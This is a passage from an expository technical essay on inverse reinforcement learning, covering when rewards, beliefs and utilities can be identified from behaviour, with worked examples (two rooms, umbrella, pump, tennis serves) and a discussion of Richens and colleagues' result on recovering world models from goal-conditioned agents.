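| Acting in R | 1 | 1 |
| Total for left, which leads to L | 0 | 0 |
| Total for right, which leads to R | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total for left after the rooms are swapped | 0.9 | −8.1 |
| Total for right after the rooms are swapped | 0 | 9 |

At first, both agents go right, and no amount of data on their choices would distinguish them. Then someone swaps the destinations, so that left leads to R and right leads to L, while each action in each state still gives the same reward. The original agent now goes left to R for a return of 0.9, while the shaped agent still goes right, which now takes it to L for a return of 9.

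The two rewards lead to the same behavior after changes that don't alter the dynamics. For example, both agents switch to the left if going right incurs a penalty of 1, and both go right if the left is closed off.

The trouble arises partly because we attached the −9 to the action of going left. If we had attached it to entering L instead, it would have moved with the room, and both agents would choose R after the swap. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping, where the reward also depends on the next state, preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics. But this doesn't solve the observer's problem, because going right never leads to L in the original environment, so the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward for that transition. As Cao and colleagues point out, only the average reward for each action matters when the dynamics are fixed.

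### Watching the agent in a second environment

An observer who had also seen the agent after the swap could tell the two rewards apart. Let $d_1$ be the advantage of left over right before the swap and $d_2$ its advantage afterwards. The room terms cancel in $d_1+d_2$, leaving twice the difference between the rewards for the two actions. The action terms cancel in $d_1-d_2$, leaving $2\cdot 0.9$ times the difference between the rewards for acting in L and in R. If $\lambda=1$ and the agent goes right 71% of the time before the swap and left 71% of the time afterwards, then $d_1=-0.9$ and $d_2=0.9$, so the two actions have the same reward and the reward for acting in R is 1 higher than for acting in L.

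Cao and colleagues give a general condition for this to work. Suppose two agents have the same reward but different transition probabilities $p$ and $\tilde p$, or different discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$. The environments are value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, if any reward fits both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: no change to the reward, apart from a constant, is harmless in both environments.

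Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action $a$, they place $I-\gamma P_a$ from the first environment beside $I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_a$ from the second, then stack the results for all actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank $2n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

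A different discount factor can be enough even if the dynamics are the same. With a discount factor of 0.5, the original agent in the example prefers right by 0.5 and the shaped one prefers it by 4.5, because the 10 in L no longer makes up for the −9. Rolland and colleagues also recovered the reward in a 100-state grid world by changing only the discount factor.

The rank test assumes exact knowledge of the dynamics. When an observer estimates them from data, a small error can make two environments look different enough to pass the test when they aren't. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a version that requires the matrix to pass by a margin that grows with the estimation error.

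Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered from an agent's behavior, no matter how many environments we observe it in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for every environment with an exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its previous value, such as the weather. If an agent gets a reward for sunshine but cannot change the weather, that reward never affects its choices. The example with two rooms also has such a variable, because the run moves from the start to a room whatever the agent does. If we added 5 to the reward for acting in each room, no swap of the rooms would reveal the change.

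If the agent can't influence the variable in the new environment either, the gap doesn't matter. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the observed environments gives the right policy in a new one if and only if observing the agent there would not narrow the set of rewards further. They tested this in a 400-state grid world with wind, using agents in four environments. They couldn't recover the reward, but the one they inferred gave the right policy when they changed how often the wind blew in each direction. This result wouldn't help us predict what the agent would do if it could control the wind.

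Choosing the environments well can matter more than collecting more data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies people who teach a learner a reward through demonstrations, comparisons of runs, corrections and emergency stops. It shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Its method first picks environments that rule out different rewards, then picks the feedback to give in each. With the same amount of feedback, learners taught this way did much better in new environments than learners whose teachers chose uniformly at random.

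### Assumptions that narrow the set

An observer with only one environment can still narrow the set by assuming something about the reward. One common assumption is that it depends only on the state. The immediate reward then drops out when we compare two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,b)\big]V(s').$$

If the differences in transition probabilities have rank $n-1$, these equations determine $V$ up to a constant, and the reward follows. Rolland and colleagues note that without this assumption, an observer needs the same rank condition to recover the reward from two discount factors.

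Assuming that the reward depends only on the state excludes the shaped reward in the example, which gives different rewards for going left and going right in the same state. The assumption can also be false. For the pump, a state-only reward would make the log-odds of running a worn pump exactly twice those of running a sound one. A controller that usually runs sound pumps and usually repairs worn ones can't satisfy this, because its log-odds of running are positive for a sound pump and negative for a worn one.

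The observer may instead know which features the reward depends on. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a standard model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity varies at random. Because productivity is exogenous, two environments did not identify an unrestricted reward, and the matrix had rank 552 rather than the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they recovered the weights exactly.

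Deadlines can take the place of a second environment, because an agent's policy changes as time runs out even though its reward doesn't. Cao and colleagues prove that a deadline is enough if the environment is deterministic and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every state within $d$ steps. The observer also has to watch the agent over a horizon of at least $d+1$ steps and know the reward at the end.

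A normalization also gives a single reward function. Economists often set the reward for one reference action in each state to zero. The equation $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma E[v(s')|s,a]$ then determines $v$, and therefore all the other rewards. van der Laan and colleagues generalize this by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy.

This is reasonable if the reference action is worth nothing, as when the action is leaving a shop without buying anything. Otherwise it can lead to false predictions. In the example with two rooms, if we set the reward to zero for going left and for the only available action in each room, the normalized reward is 0.9 for going right and 0 for everything else. This reward fits the original behaviour perfectly, but it predicts that the agent will keep going right, to L, after the swap.

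In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) instead select a reward by least squares. They say that this picks one of the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity.

### Wrong models of the agent's rationality

Every method so far assumes a particular relation between the agent's reward and its behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far the agent can depart from the assumed relation before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They analyse three models of the agent. An optimal agent always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the action's value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The third agent maximizes reward plus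 entropy, as in the formulas above.

The last two are easy to confuse because both use a softmax. Suppose door A leads to a room with one option, worth 1, and door B leads to a room with three options, each worth 1.5. The discount factor is 0.9, $\lambda$ is 1, and going through a door gives no reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent values door A at 0.9 and door B at 1.35, so it chooses B 61% of the time.

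Under the entropy model, having three options adds $\log 3$, or about 1.10, to the value of the second room. An observer who assumes this model and sees the agent choose B only 61% of the time concludes that each option there is worth 0.40. A system trained to maximize the inferred reward will always choose door A, although the original agent prefers B.

A small mistake about the discount factor can be just as harmful when the reward is ambiguous. Suppose an observer assumes that an optimal agent in the example with two rooms has a discount factor of 0.9. A shaped reward with a potential of −1,000 for L, which gives −900 for going left and 1,000 for acting in L, then fits the agent's behavior. If the true discount factor is 0.91, going left is worth 10 under this reward and going right only 0.91, so the inferred reward wrongly predicts that the agent will go left, even though the environment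 has not changed.

People depart from these models in larger ways. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk, while most methods assume exponential discounting and risk neutrality. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found in experiments that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate one reduces them. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed that mistakes about which options the agent had can be catastrophic.

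Learning the model of behaviour from data, as well as the reward, is difficult. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the two in separate steps and, as Skalse and Abate report, ran into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that learning both at once from the same behaviour always allows degenerate solutions, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. For instance, the same behaviour fits both an agent that always takes the best action for a reward $r$ and an agent that always takes the worst action for $-r$.

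## Why choices do not separate beliefs from utilities

An observer who infers a reward from behaviour usually assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. If the agent's beliefs may be wrong, the observer has to infer them from the same choices, which different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain equally well. A man may carry an umbrella because he expects rain or because he hates getting wet. His choice depends only on probability multiplied by utility, so a higher value for one can offset a lower value for the other.

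### The exchange

Let $p(s)$ be the agent's probability for state $s$, and $u(s,a)$ its utility from taking action $a$ in that state. The agent takes the action with the highest $\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a)$. Now choose a positive factor $c(s)$ for each state, such that the new probabilities $c(s)\,p(s)$ still sum to 1, and divide the utilities in each state by the same factor. Since

$$\sum_s \big[c(s)\,p(s)\big]\cdot\frac{u(s,a)}{c(s)} = \sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a),$$

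every action keeps its expected utility and every choice stays the same.

By choosing the factors, we can turn any belief into any other that rules out the same states. If utility may depend on the state, we can therefore attribute wildly false probabilities to an agent, and we can always attribute the true ones. If the agent ignores a real possibility altogether, we can say that it doesn't care what happens in that state.

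Suppose an agent believes that the chance of rain is 0.3. Getting wet has utility −10, carrying an umbrella has utility −2, and staying dry without one has utility 0. A rival description doubles the probability of rain to 0.6 and halves the utilities in the rain. The probability of dry weather falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so the utility of carrying an umbrella in dry weather falls from −2 to −3.5 to compensate.

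| | The 0.3 agent | The 0.6 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting wet | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of carrying in the rain | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of carrying in the dry | 2 | 3.5 |
| Expected cost of leaving the umbrella at home | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cost of carrying it | 2 | 2 |
| Leaving it, after evidence that favours dry weather 3 to 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Carrying it, after the same evidence | 2 | 2.67 |
| Leaving it, if the chance of rain is set at 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
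| Carrying it, if the chance of rain is set at 0.25 | 2 | 2.88 |

Both agents carry the umbrella at first, and both leave it at home after the evidence of dry weather. Evidence can't make their choices differ if they agree about its likelihood $L(s)$ in each state. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by $L(s)$ and then divides by a total. The factors $c(s)$ still cancel. The two agents divide by different totals, but each total rescales that agent's expected costs for both actions equally, so the same action still has the lower expected cost.

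The two agents can choose differently once they both replace their own beliefs with the same known chance. Suppose an experimenter installs a sprinkler that soaks one passer-by in four, and both agents adopt 0.25 as their probability of getting soaked. The agent whose original probability was 0.3 carries the umbrella, and the agent whose original probability was 0.6 leaves it at home. Their choices differ whenever the shared probability is between 0.2 and about 0.47.

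This test assumes that the agent adopts the chance it is given. An observer could still say that the 0.6 agent, when told 0.25, believes 0.54 because it always multiplies the stated odds of a soaking by 3.5. That agent would also carry the umbrella, so the two descriptions would again predict the same choice.

### Savage's assumption and its critics

Savage's theorem derives a unique probability from choices only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If carrying an umbrella counts as one outcome, this assumption selects the 0.3 agent and rules out the 0.6 agent, which minds carrying it more when it is dry than when it rains.

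The assumption that the utility of money is the same in every state also gives tests of expected utility much of their power to rule out choices. In Echenique and Saito's example, someone twice buys claims that each pay out in one of two states, and no single belief and concave utility of money can explain both purchases. If the utility of money may differ between the states, both purchases fit any belief that gives each state some probability.

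Sometimes the assumption is plainly false. In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann described to Savage a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Suppose the man thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, and money would be worth three times as much to him if she lived. He then bets as if her chance of survival were 75%, because his bets reflect both how likely he thinks she is to survive and how much money would be worth to him in each case.

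A deeper criticism is that choices can't test the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. The economist Edi Karni distinguishes state-independent *preferences* from state-independent *utilities*. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, which a tester can check. The 0.6 agent meets this requirement, since halving the 0.3 agent's costs in the rain and multiplying them by 1.75 in the dry doesn't change the order of the outcomes. It also ranks every act that Savage's theorem considers exactly as the 0.3 agent does, so both satisfy all the axioms. Only the convention that utilities are state-independent singles out a probability. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler 1991) develops axioms within Savage's framework for preferences that depend on the event.

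Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) show in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the convention can give different probabilities depending on what we count as the same outcome. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar if A happens and winning a dollar if B happens. If a dollar has the same utility in both states, A and B are equally likely. Now suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if A happens and 200 yen if B happens. A prize of 200 yen is then worth two dollars in A and one in B, so the agent values it twice as much in A. If yen have the same utility in both states, A has a probability of 2/3. The agent's bets are consistent with both assumptions, so we can't use them to choose between the currencies.

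Extra kinds of choice would help separate beliefs from utilities. In 1973 Peter Fishburn derived unique probabilities alongside state-dependent utilities by assuming that agents can compare acts conditional on different events, such as carrying an umbrella given rain and carrying one given dry weather. Ordinary choices don't reveal such comparisons, because agents can't choose the weather. If an experimenter offered a choice of weather to agents already holding umbrellas, the 0.3 agent would be indifferent and the 0.6 agent would give up to 2.5 to make it rain.

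Even then, the observer must take both sets of losses literally. Adding 2.5 to every loss the 0.6 agent faces in the rain doesn't change its umbrella choices, but it makes this agent indifferent to the weather as well.

### Sequences of actions

An observer has more to infer when the agent takes a sequence of actions. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of probabilities in a policy. For the pump with two states and two actions, an observer who knows neither goals nor beliefs must infer four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor from the two probabilities that define a randomized policy.

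The formula that recovers a reward from a randomizing policy makes the problem explicit. Take any beliefs $\tilde p$ about the dynamics, any discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ and any function $v$ of the state, and define

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

An agent with this reward, these beliefs and this discount factor follows $\pi$ exactly. The proof is the same as for an agent that knows the true dynamics, because no step depends on the dynamics being true.

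Suppose a controller repairs a worn pump 80% of the time. Let $\lambda$ be 1, and let $v$ be 6 for a sound pump and 2 for a worn one. If the controller believes that repairs always work and its discount factor is ½, the reward for a repair is −1.22. If it believes that only a quarter of repairs work, with the same discount factor, the reward is +0.28. If it believes that repairs always work but its discount factor is 0.9, the reward is −3.62. With the rewards for the other actions adjusted to match, all three descriptions fit the policy perfectly.

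Economists usually remove much of this freedom by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" methods make the same assumption. These methods learn from observed transitions without estimating the dynamics, as if the agent had expected those transitions with the right frequencies. Rawat and Rust also cite Abbring and Daljord (2020), who showed that the discount factor can be recovered under rational expectations and certain restrictions on the reward.

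Other assumptions leave room for false beliefs. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, inferred beliefs and rewards together for a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears at random, and the colour of the box gives an unreliable clue to whether food is there. The animal was wrong about the rates. It thought, for instance, that food appeared in one box with probability 0.2 per step, when the true probability was 0.15. Food gave it a reward of 1, with a penalty of 0.3 for opening a box and 0.2 for each step of travel. From the animal's actions and the colours it saw, the method recovered both its mistaken model and these penalties.

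This doesn't contradict the exchange, because Wu and colleagues' assumptions rule the exchange out. They assume that the animal knows how the task works and is wrong only about a few numbers, and that the penalty for opening a box is the same whether or not there is food inside. The simulated animal was built to meet these assumptions, but a real animal might not.

### Known goals on the tennis court

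Knowing the goal makes it easier to infer beliefs, and in professional sport the goal seems obvious. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied where top players aim their serves. One player serves throughout a game, and the first player to have at least four points and a lead of two wins it. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and presumably wants to win the game.

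The relevant beliefs are the chance that a serve in each direction lands in and the chance of then winning the rally. Both may depend on the score and on where the last two first serves went. Anderson and colleagues calculate that an unrestricted model would need 4,536 parameters for each pair of players, including those that describe the server's choices. Their restricted model describes the beliefs with 32. Rawat and Rust note that beliefs can be identified here both because the reward is known and because of restrictions like these.

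Anderson and colleagues first estimated the true probabilities from what happened after each serve. By these estimates, servers did not always choose the best direction. If Rafael Nadal had done so, his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would have risen from 71% to about 92%, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. The researchers then looked for beliefs that would make the players' actual serves the best choices.

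The beliefs we infer from a tennis player's serves depend on how far ahead we assume he plans. Rafael Nadal won about 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. The beliefs that best explain his serves imply that he would win only 64% of those games if he planned for the whole game, but 81% if he planned just for the current point.

Planning for the point fitted best for four of the ten pairs of players, planning for the single serve for three, and planning for the whole game for one. For the other two pairs, a purely statistical description of the serves fitted better than all three models. So even though everyone agrees that the players want to win, whether a player seems pessimistic or roughly right about his chances can depend on how far ahead we assume he plans.

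Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the lost games to wrong beliefs rather than to an inability to optimize. With the right probabilities, a server who planned only for the current point would do almost as well as one who planned for the whole game. This is a good argument against blaming short-sightedness, but it doesn't rule out a server who knows the probabilities and finds some serves tiring, since the model gives reward only for winning. The estimated beliefs also don't come from choices alone. The same 32 parameters are fitted to both the serves and the results of the points, so the estimates are a compromise between the two.

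### Does simplicity pick out the right description?

Choosing the simplest description that fits does not reveal the agent's beliefs and utilities in the umbrella example. The 0.3 agent is simpler than the 0.6 agent, since it needs three numbers (0.3, 10 and 2) rather than four, but a habit is simpler still because it needs only one. Both agents carry the umbrella unless the evidence favours dry weather by more than 12 to 7, and a creature that simply followed this rule would have no beliefs about rain and no objection to getting wet.

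Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about degenerate solutions shows why choosing the simplest explanation fails in general. They divide an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the agent's beliefs, biases and mistakes. The 0.3 and 0.6 agents have different planners as well as different rewards. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward fit any policy. One is a perfect maximizer with a reward for following the policy, and another is a perfect minimizer with the opposite reward. A third has a reward of zero and a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is.

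The measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Suppose we have the shortest program for the sensible pair, which contains the agent's real goals and biases. Applying that pair's planner to its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. The shortest program for each absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the one for the sensible pair, however complicated the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the programs for the absurd pairs are probably shorter, because the sensible pair contains information about what the agent wants that can't be determined from the policy.

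Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in 2019 that similar reasoning would prevent physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions. He also suggested that the shortest description of a person's policy might well use their real goals and biases, which the theorem does not rule out. But even if he is right, the absurd pairs are still at most a constant longer than the shortest pair, and which pair is shortest may depend on the programming language. The stakes also differ, because physicists can predict the same history from either description, while a helper that mistook a minimizer for a maximizer would work against the person it was trying to help.

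Another reply is that we often have evidence besides behaviour. Engineers can look inside a network for one part that predicts the weather and another that scores the results. This seems the most promising way to separate beliefs from utilities in artificial systems, though someone still has to decide what makes a part count as a belief.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simple normative assumptions would be enough to solve the problem, but that these assumptions can't come from observation. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, for example that someone who complains about being wet didn't want to be wet.

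### Beliefs that are not probabilities

So far the beliefs have always been probabilities, but they don't have to be. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the preferences in a representation theorem also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected utility framework.

In his best-known example, an agent's degree of belief is $b = 9p+1$, which runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. The 0.3 agent then believes in rain to degree 3.7 and in dry weather to degree 7.3. These add up to 11, although the agent believes to degree 10 that one or the other will happen. If the agent weights each utility by $(b-1)/9$ instead of by $b$, it makes the same choices as before.

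Philosophers who think degrees of belief are real psychological states have to say whether this agent differs from the original or is the same agent described in different units. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* extends Zynda's example and proposes an account of when two representations have the same content.

Changes of circumstance suggest a practical answer. When the experimenter sets the chance of a soaking at 0.25, the agent with the odd scale records 3.25, weights the outcomes by 0.25 and carries its umbrella, just as the 0.3 agent does. No experiment on their choices can distinguish the two, so their descriptions are equivalent for prediction. The 0.6 agent leaves its umbrella at home, so it needs a different description. Tilted beliefs that can stand in for risk aversion are also a different description, because they lead to different choices from risk aversion once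 the agent can pick which side of a bet to take.

The scale matters to someone who reads the numbers directly. An engineer who found 3.7 and 7.3 inside a system and assumed they were proportional to probabilities would put the chance of rain at 34%.

### Why selection can favour errors that cancel

Evolution and training select agents by what they do, so they don't favour an agent with true beliefs over one with false beliefs that behaves the same way. A creature built like the 0.6 agent carries its umbrella on the same days as one built like the 0.3 agent, and it stays just as dry.

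Selection can even favour the false belief. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the true costs are 10 for being caught in the rain without an umbrella and 2 for carrying one. A creature has inherited the 0.6 agent's costs instead. If it correctly believes that the chance of rain is 0.3, it calculates an expected cost of 1.5 for leaving the umbrella at home and 2.75 for carrying it. It therefore leaves the umbrella, at a true average cost of 3 a day. If it believed the chance was above about 0.47, it would carry the umbrella, at a true cost of only 2. As long as the inherited costs stay wrong, its descendants do better if they overestimate the chance of rain by at least that much.

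Economists who study evolution have found several versions of this effect. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, Evolution and Utility*, start from errors in belief. If people understood perfectly how their actions affected their number of descendants, evolution would only need to make them want descendants. Because they don't, attaching utility directly to things like food can lead to more descendants, and so can letting utility depend on tempting options that the person doesn't choose.

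Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, start from errors in utility instead. They argue that people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little compensates for a distorted sense of payoffs. Suppose an agent perceives a prize of 100 as 50, and must choose between a 10% chance of that prize and a sure 8. The gamble is worth 10 on average, but with accurate probabilities it seems worth only 5, so the agent turns it down. If the agent treats 10% as 20%, the gamble seems worth 10 and the agent rightly accepts.

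The repair can cause mistakes in other choices. If the same agent is offered a sure 4 or a 10% chance of 30, and it perceives the 10% correctly, it values the gamble at 6 instead of 3 and wrongly takes it. The best distortion overall depends on how often each kind of choice comes up. Correcting only the agent's probabilities could leave it worse off.

*Perceiving Prospects Properly* (Steiner and Stewart, 2016) shows that noise can have a similar effect without any prior bias in utility. Suppose two options are both worth 5, and the agent independently perceives each as 4 or 6 with equal probability. Whichever looks better will seem worth 5.5 on average, although each perception is unbiased. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. Steiner and Stewart prove that the best correction again involves overweighting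 rare events and underweighting common ones.

These are models of evolution, but the argument applies to any process that adjusts an agent only by how well it acts. If reinforcement learning rewards a network for staying dry and penalizes it for carrying an umbrella, it will strengthen whatever makes the network carry the umbrella on the right days. That can include an inflated estimate of rain, if the network's internal penalties are wrong in a way that offsets it. If engineers then replace the estimate with an accurate forecast but leave the internal penalties alone, the network will carry the umbrella too rarely and start getting wet.

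Training the network on predictions as well would reduce the problem. If it were also scored on the accuracy of its weather forecasts, an inflated estimate would lower its score even on days when it made the right choice about the umbrella. This helps only if the network uses the same estimate when it decides whether to carry the umbrella.

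## Reading a world model off an agent whose goals are known

An observer who knows an agent's utility function can't mistake a false belief for an unusual utility. Many AI systems are given their goals as instructions, so an observer can choose the goal and watch what the system does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if such a system is good enough at enough different goals, an observer can recover the true transition probabilities of its environment from its choices, to within a known error.

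### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Depth is the number of sub-goals, so "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of two. A goal can also include alternatives, such as a maintenance robot's goal to fix a machine or else find an engineer. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

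The policy deterministically maps a goal and the history so far to an action. It has a failure rate of $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal no deeper than $n$, it succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves half the time. The assumption concerns only how often the agent succeeds, so the agent need not satisfy Savage's axioms, and its reasons for pursuing the goals it is given don't matter.

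### Finding where the agent switches

Take the pump again, which wears out on half of the runs that start with a sound pump, and which a repair always fixes. Suppose that the controller now accepts instructions, and that the pump starts worn. To find out how likely a run is to wear out a sound pump, we give the controller a goal with two alternatives, for some number $k$:

- run the pump first, and then have at most $k$ of the next ten runs of a sound pump wear it out; or
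- repair the pump first, and then have more than $k$ of those ten runs wear it out.

The first action does not affect the ten runs, but it commits the controller to one alternative. After that, the controller can only run the pump when it is sound and repair it when it is worn. The number of wear-outs $X$ follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chances of success.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ wear-outs | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
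|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Repair |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Repair |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Run |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Run |

As we raise $k$, a controller that never fails switches from repairing to running at $k=5$, the median number of wear-outs in ten runs. Dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.5 for the probability of wear-out. The median is 5 only if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

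A less reliable controller may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.4, it may pick an option with a 0.38 chance over one with a 0.62 chance, because 0.38 is just over 60% of 0.62. It could therefore switch at 4, 5 or 6, and the estimate would be from 0.4 to 0.6. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers all the transition probabilities.

### How large the error can be

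Each run takes two sub-goals (run a sound pump, then get the specified result), and the first action takes one more. Ten runs therefore need a depth of 21, and $N$ runs need $n = 2N+1$. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat p$ of a transition probability $p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To derive the bound, let $k^*$ be the value at which the agent switches. One step earlier, it still bet on at least $k^*$ wear-outs, so $P(X\ge k^*)$ must be at least $1-\delta$ times $P(X<k^*)$, and therefore at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, the chance that $X$ is $t$ or more standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$. So $k^*$ is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations above the mean, and the same argument gives the same limit below the mean. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$,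 so dividing by $N$ and substituting $N=(n-1)/2$ gives the bound.

For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and no failures, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/100}$, about 0.07. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, the bound rises to 0.22. The bound is loose for the best agents. The median of a binomial distribution is never more than 1 away from its mean, so an agent that never fails at this depth gives an estimate within 1/50, or 0.02, of the true probability.

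For any failure rate below 1, even one close to 1, the error shrinks to zero as the depth grows, provided the agent keeps to that failure rate at every depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a policy is not optimal and its actions depend only on the goal and the current state, it exceeds any given failure rate below 1 at some depth, because small errors compound. An agent that does 1% worse than possible at a sub-goal, for example, succeeds less than 1% as often as possible if it has to achieve that sub-goal 500 times in a row.

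### Rare events and immediate goals

The bound is smaller for rare transitions, but it shrinks more slowly than the probability itself. At a probability of 0.001, a depth of 101 and no failures, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability.

Suppose a run has a small chance of making the pump explode, and that someone can always rebuild it. We let the controller bet on either no explosions in 50 runs or at least one. A bet on no explosions wins with probability 0.95 if the chance per run is 1 in 1,000, with probability 0.61 if it is 1 in 100, and with certainty if explosions are impossible. The controller makes the same choice in all three cases, so the estimate of the chance is zero in each. On these goals, a controller that believed explosions were impossible would do as well as one that knew the true risk, as long as that risk was below about 1.4% per run. Competence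 at this depth therefore does little to rule out a false belief about a rare disaster.

Agents that pursue only immediate results reveal even less. Suppose that every goal concerns the very next state. If the controller is told to have a sound pump at the next step, it repairs a worn one. Repairing would also be optimal if running and repairing the pump were equally likely to leave it sound, whatever that probability was. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, even perfect performance on such goals puts no limit on any transition probability.

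### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method, which compares streaks. If a pump wears out on 30% of runs, a good controller would choose to bet that the next run wears it out (0.30) over betting that it survives four runs in a row (0.24), but would choose three survivals in a row (0.34) over one wear-out. These two choices place the probability of wear-out between 0.28 and 0.32.

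The test environment had 20 states, five actions and random transition probabilities. The agent explored at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, estimated the probabilities from what it saw, and planned with those estimates. The method then estimated the true probabilities from the agent's choices alone. After 10,000 steps of exploration, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200. After 500 steps, it was 0.171 at depth 10 and 0.155 at depth 600. Deeper goals probably helped so little after 500 steps because the method was already recovering the agent's own estimates, which were poor.

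At every depth, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about it. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agent learned to handle deeper goals, so the method seems to work even when the agent is good only on average. But the researchers had built this agent around an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the method can read out an existing model, not how well it works on an agent trained without one.

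### What competence implies about beliefs

If the agent is competent in the real environment, the estimate is close to the true probability. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent's policy is instead nearly optimal *according to its own world model*, the same algorithm recovers that model, with the same error bound.

When both assumptions hold, the estimate is close to both the truth and the agent's belief, so the belief must be close to the truth. At depth 101 with no failures, the truth and the belief are each within about 0.07 of the estimate, so the distortion can't exceed about 0.14. A larger distortion would have made the agent fail at some of the goals. Reading the estimate as the agent's belief requires that the agent actually wants what the goal specifies, since otherwise its beliefs and utilities could offset each other again.

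None of this shows that the agent plans. A lookup table that lists the right first action for each goal also switches actions at $k=5$, so it encodes the probability of a wear-out even though it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one. They also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right in the sense that whatever filled in the table needed information about the probabilities, but a table and a planner may behave very differently on goals that the table doesn't list.

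The theorem also doesn't cover a policy trained for one fixed goal, which is what most reinforcement learning produces. Even if we know the sensible pump controller's rewards and that it is optimal, we can infer from its repairing worn pumps only that the chance a repair works is between ⅜ and 1. The theorem's precision comes from giving the same agent many different goals.

### Randomized policies and hidden states

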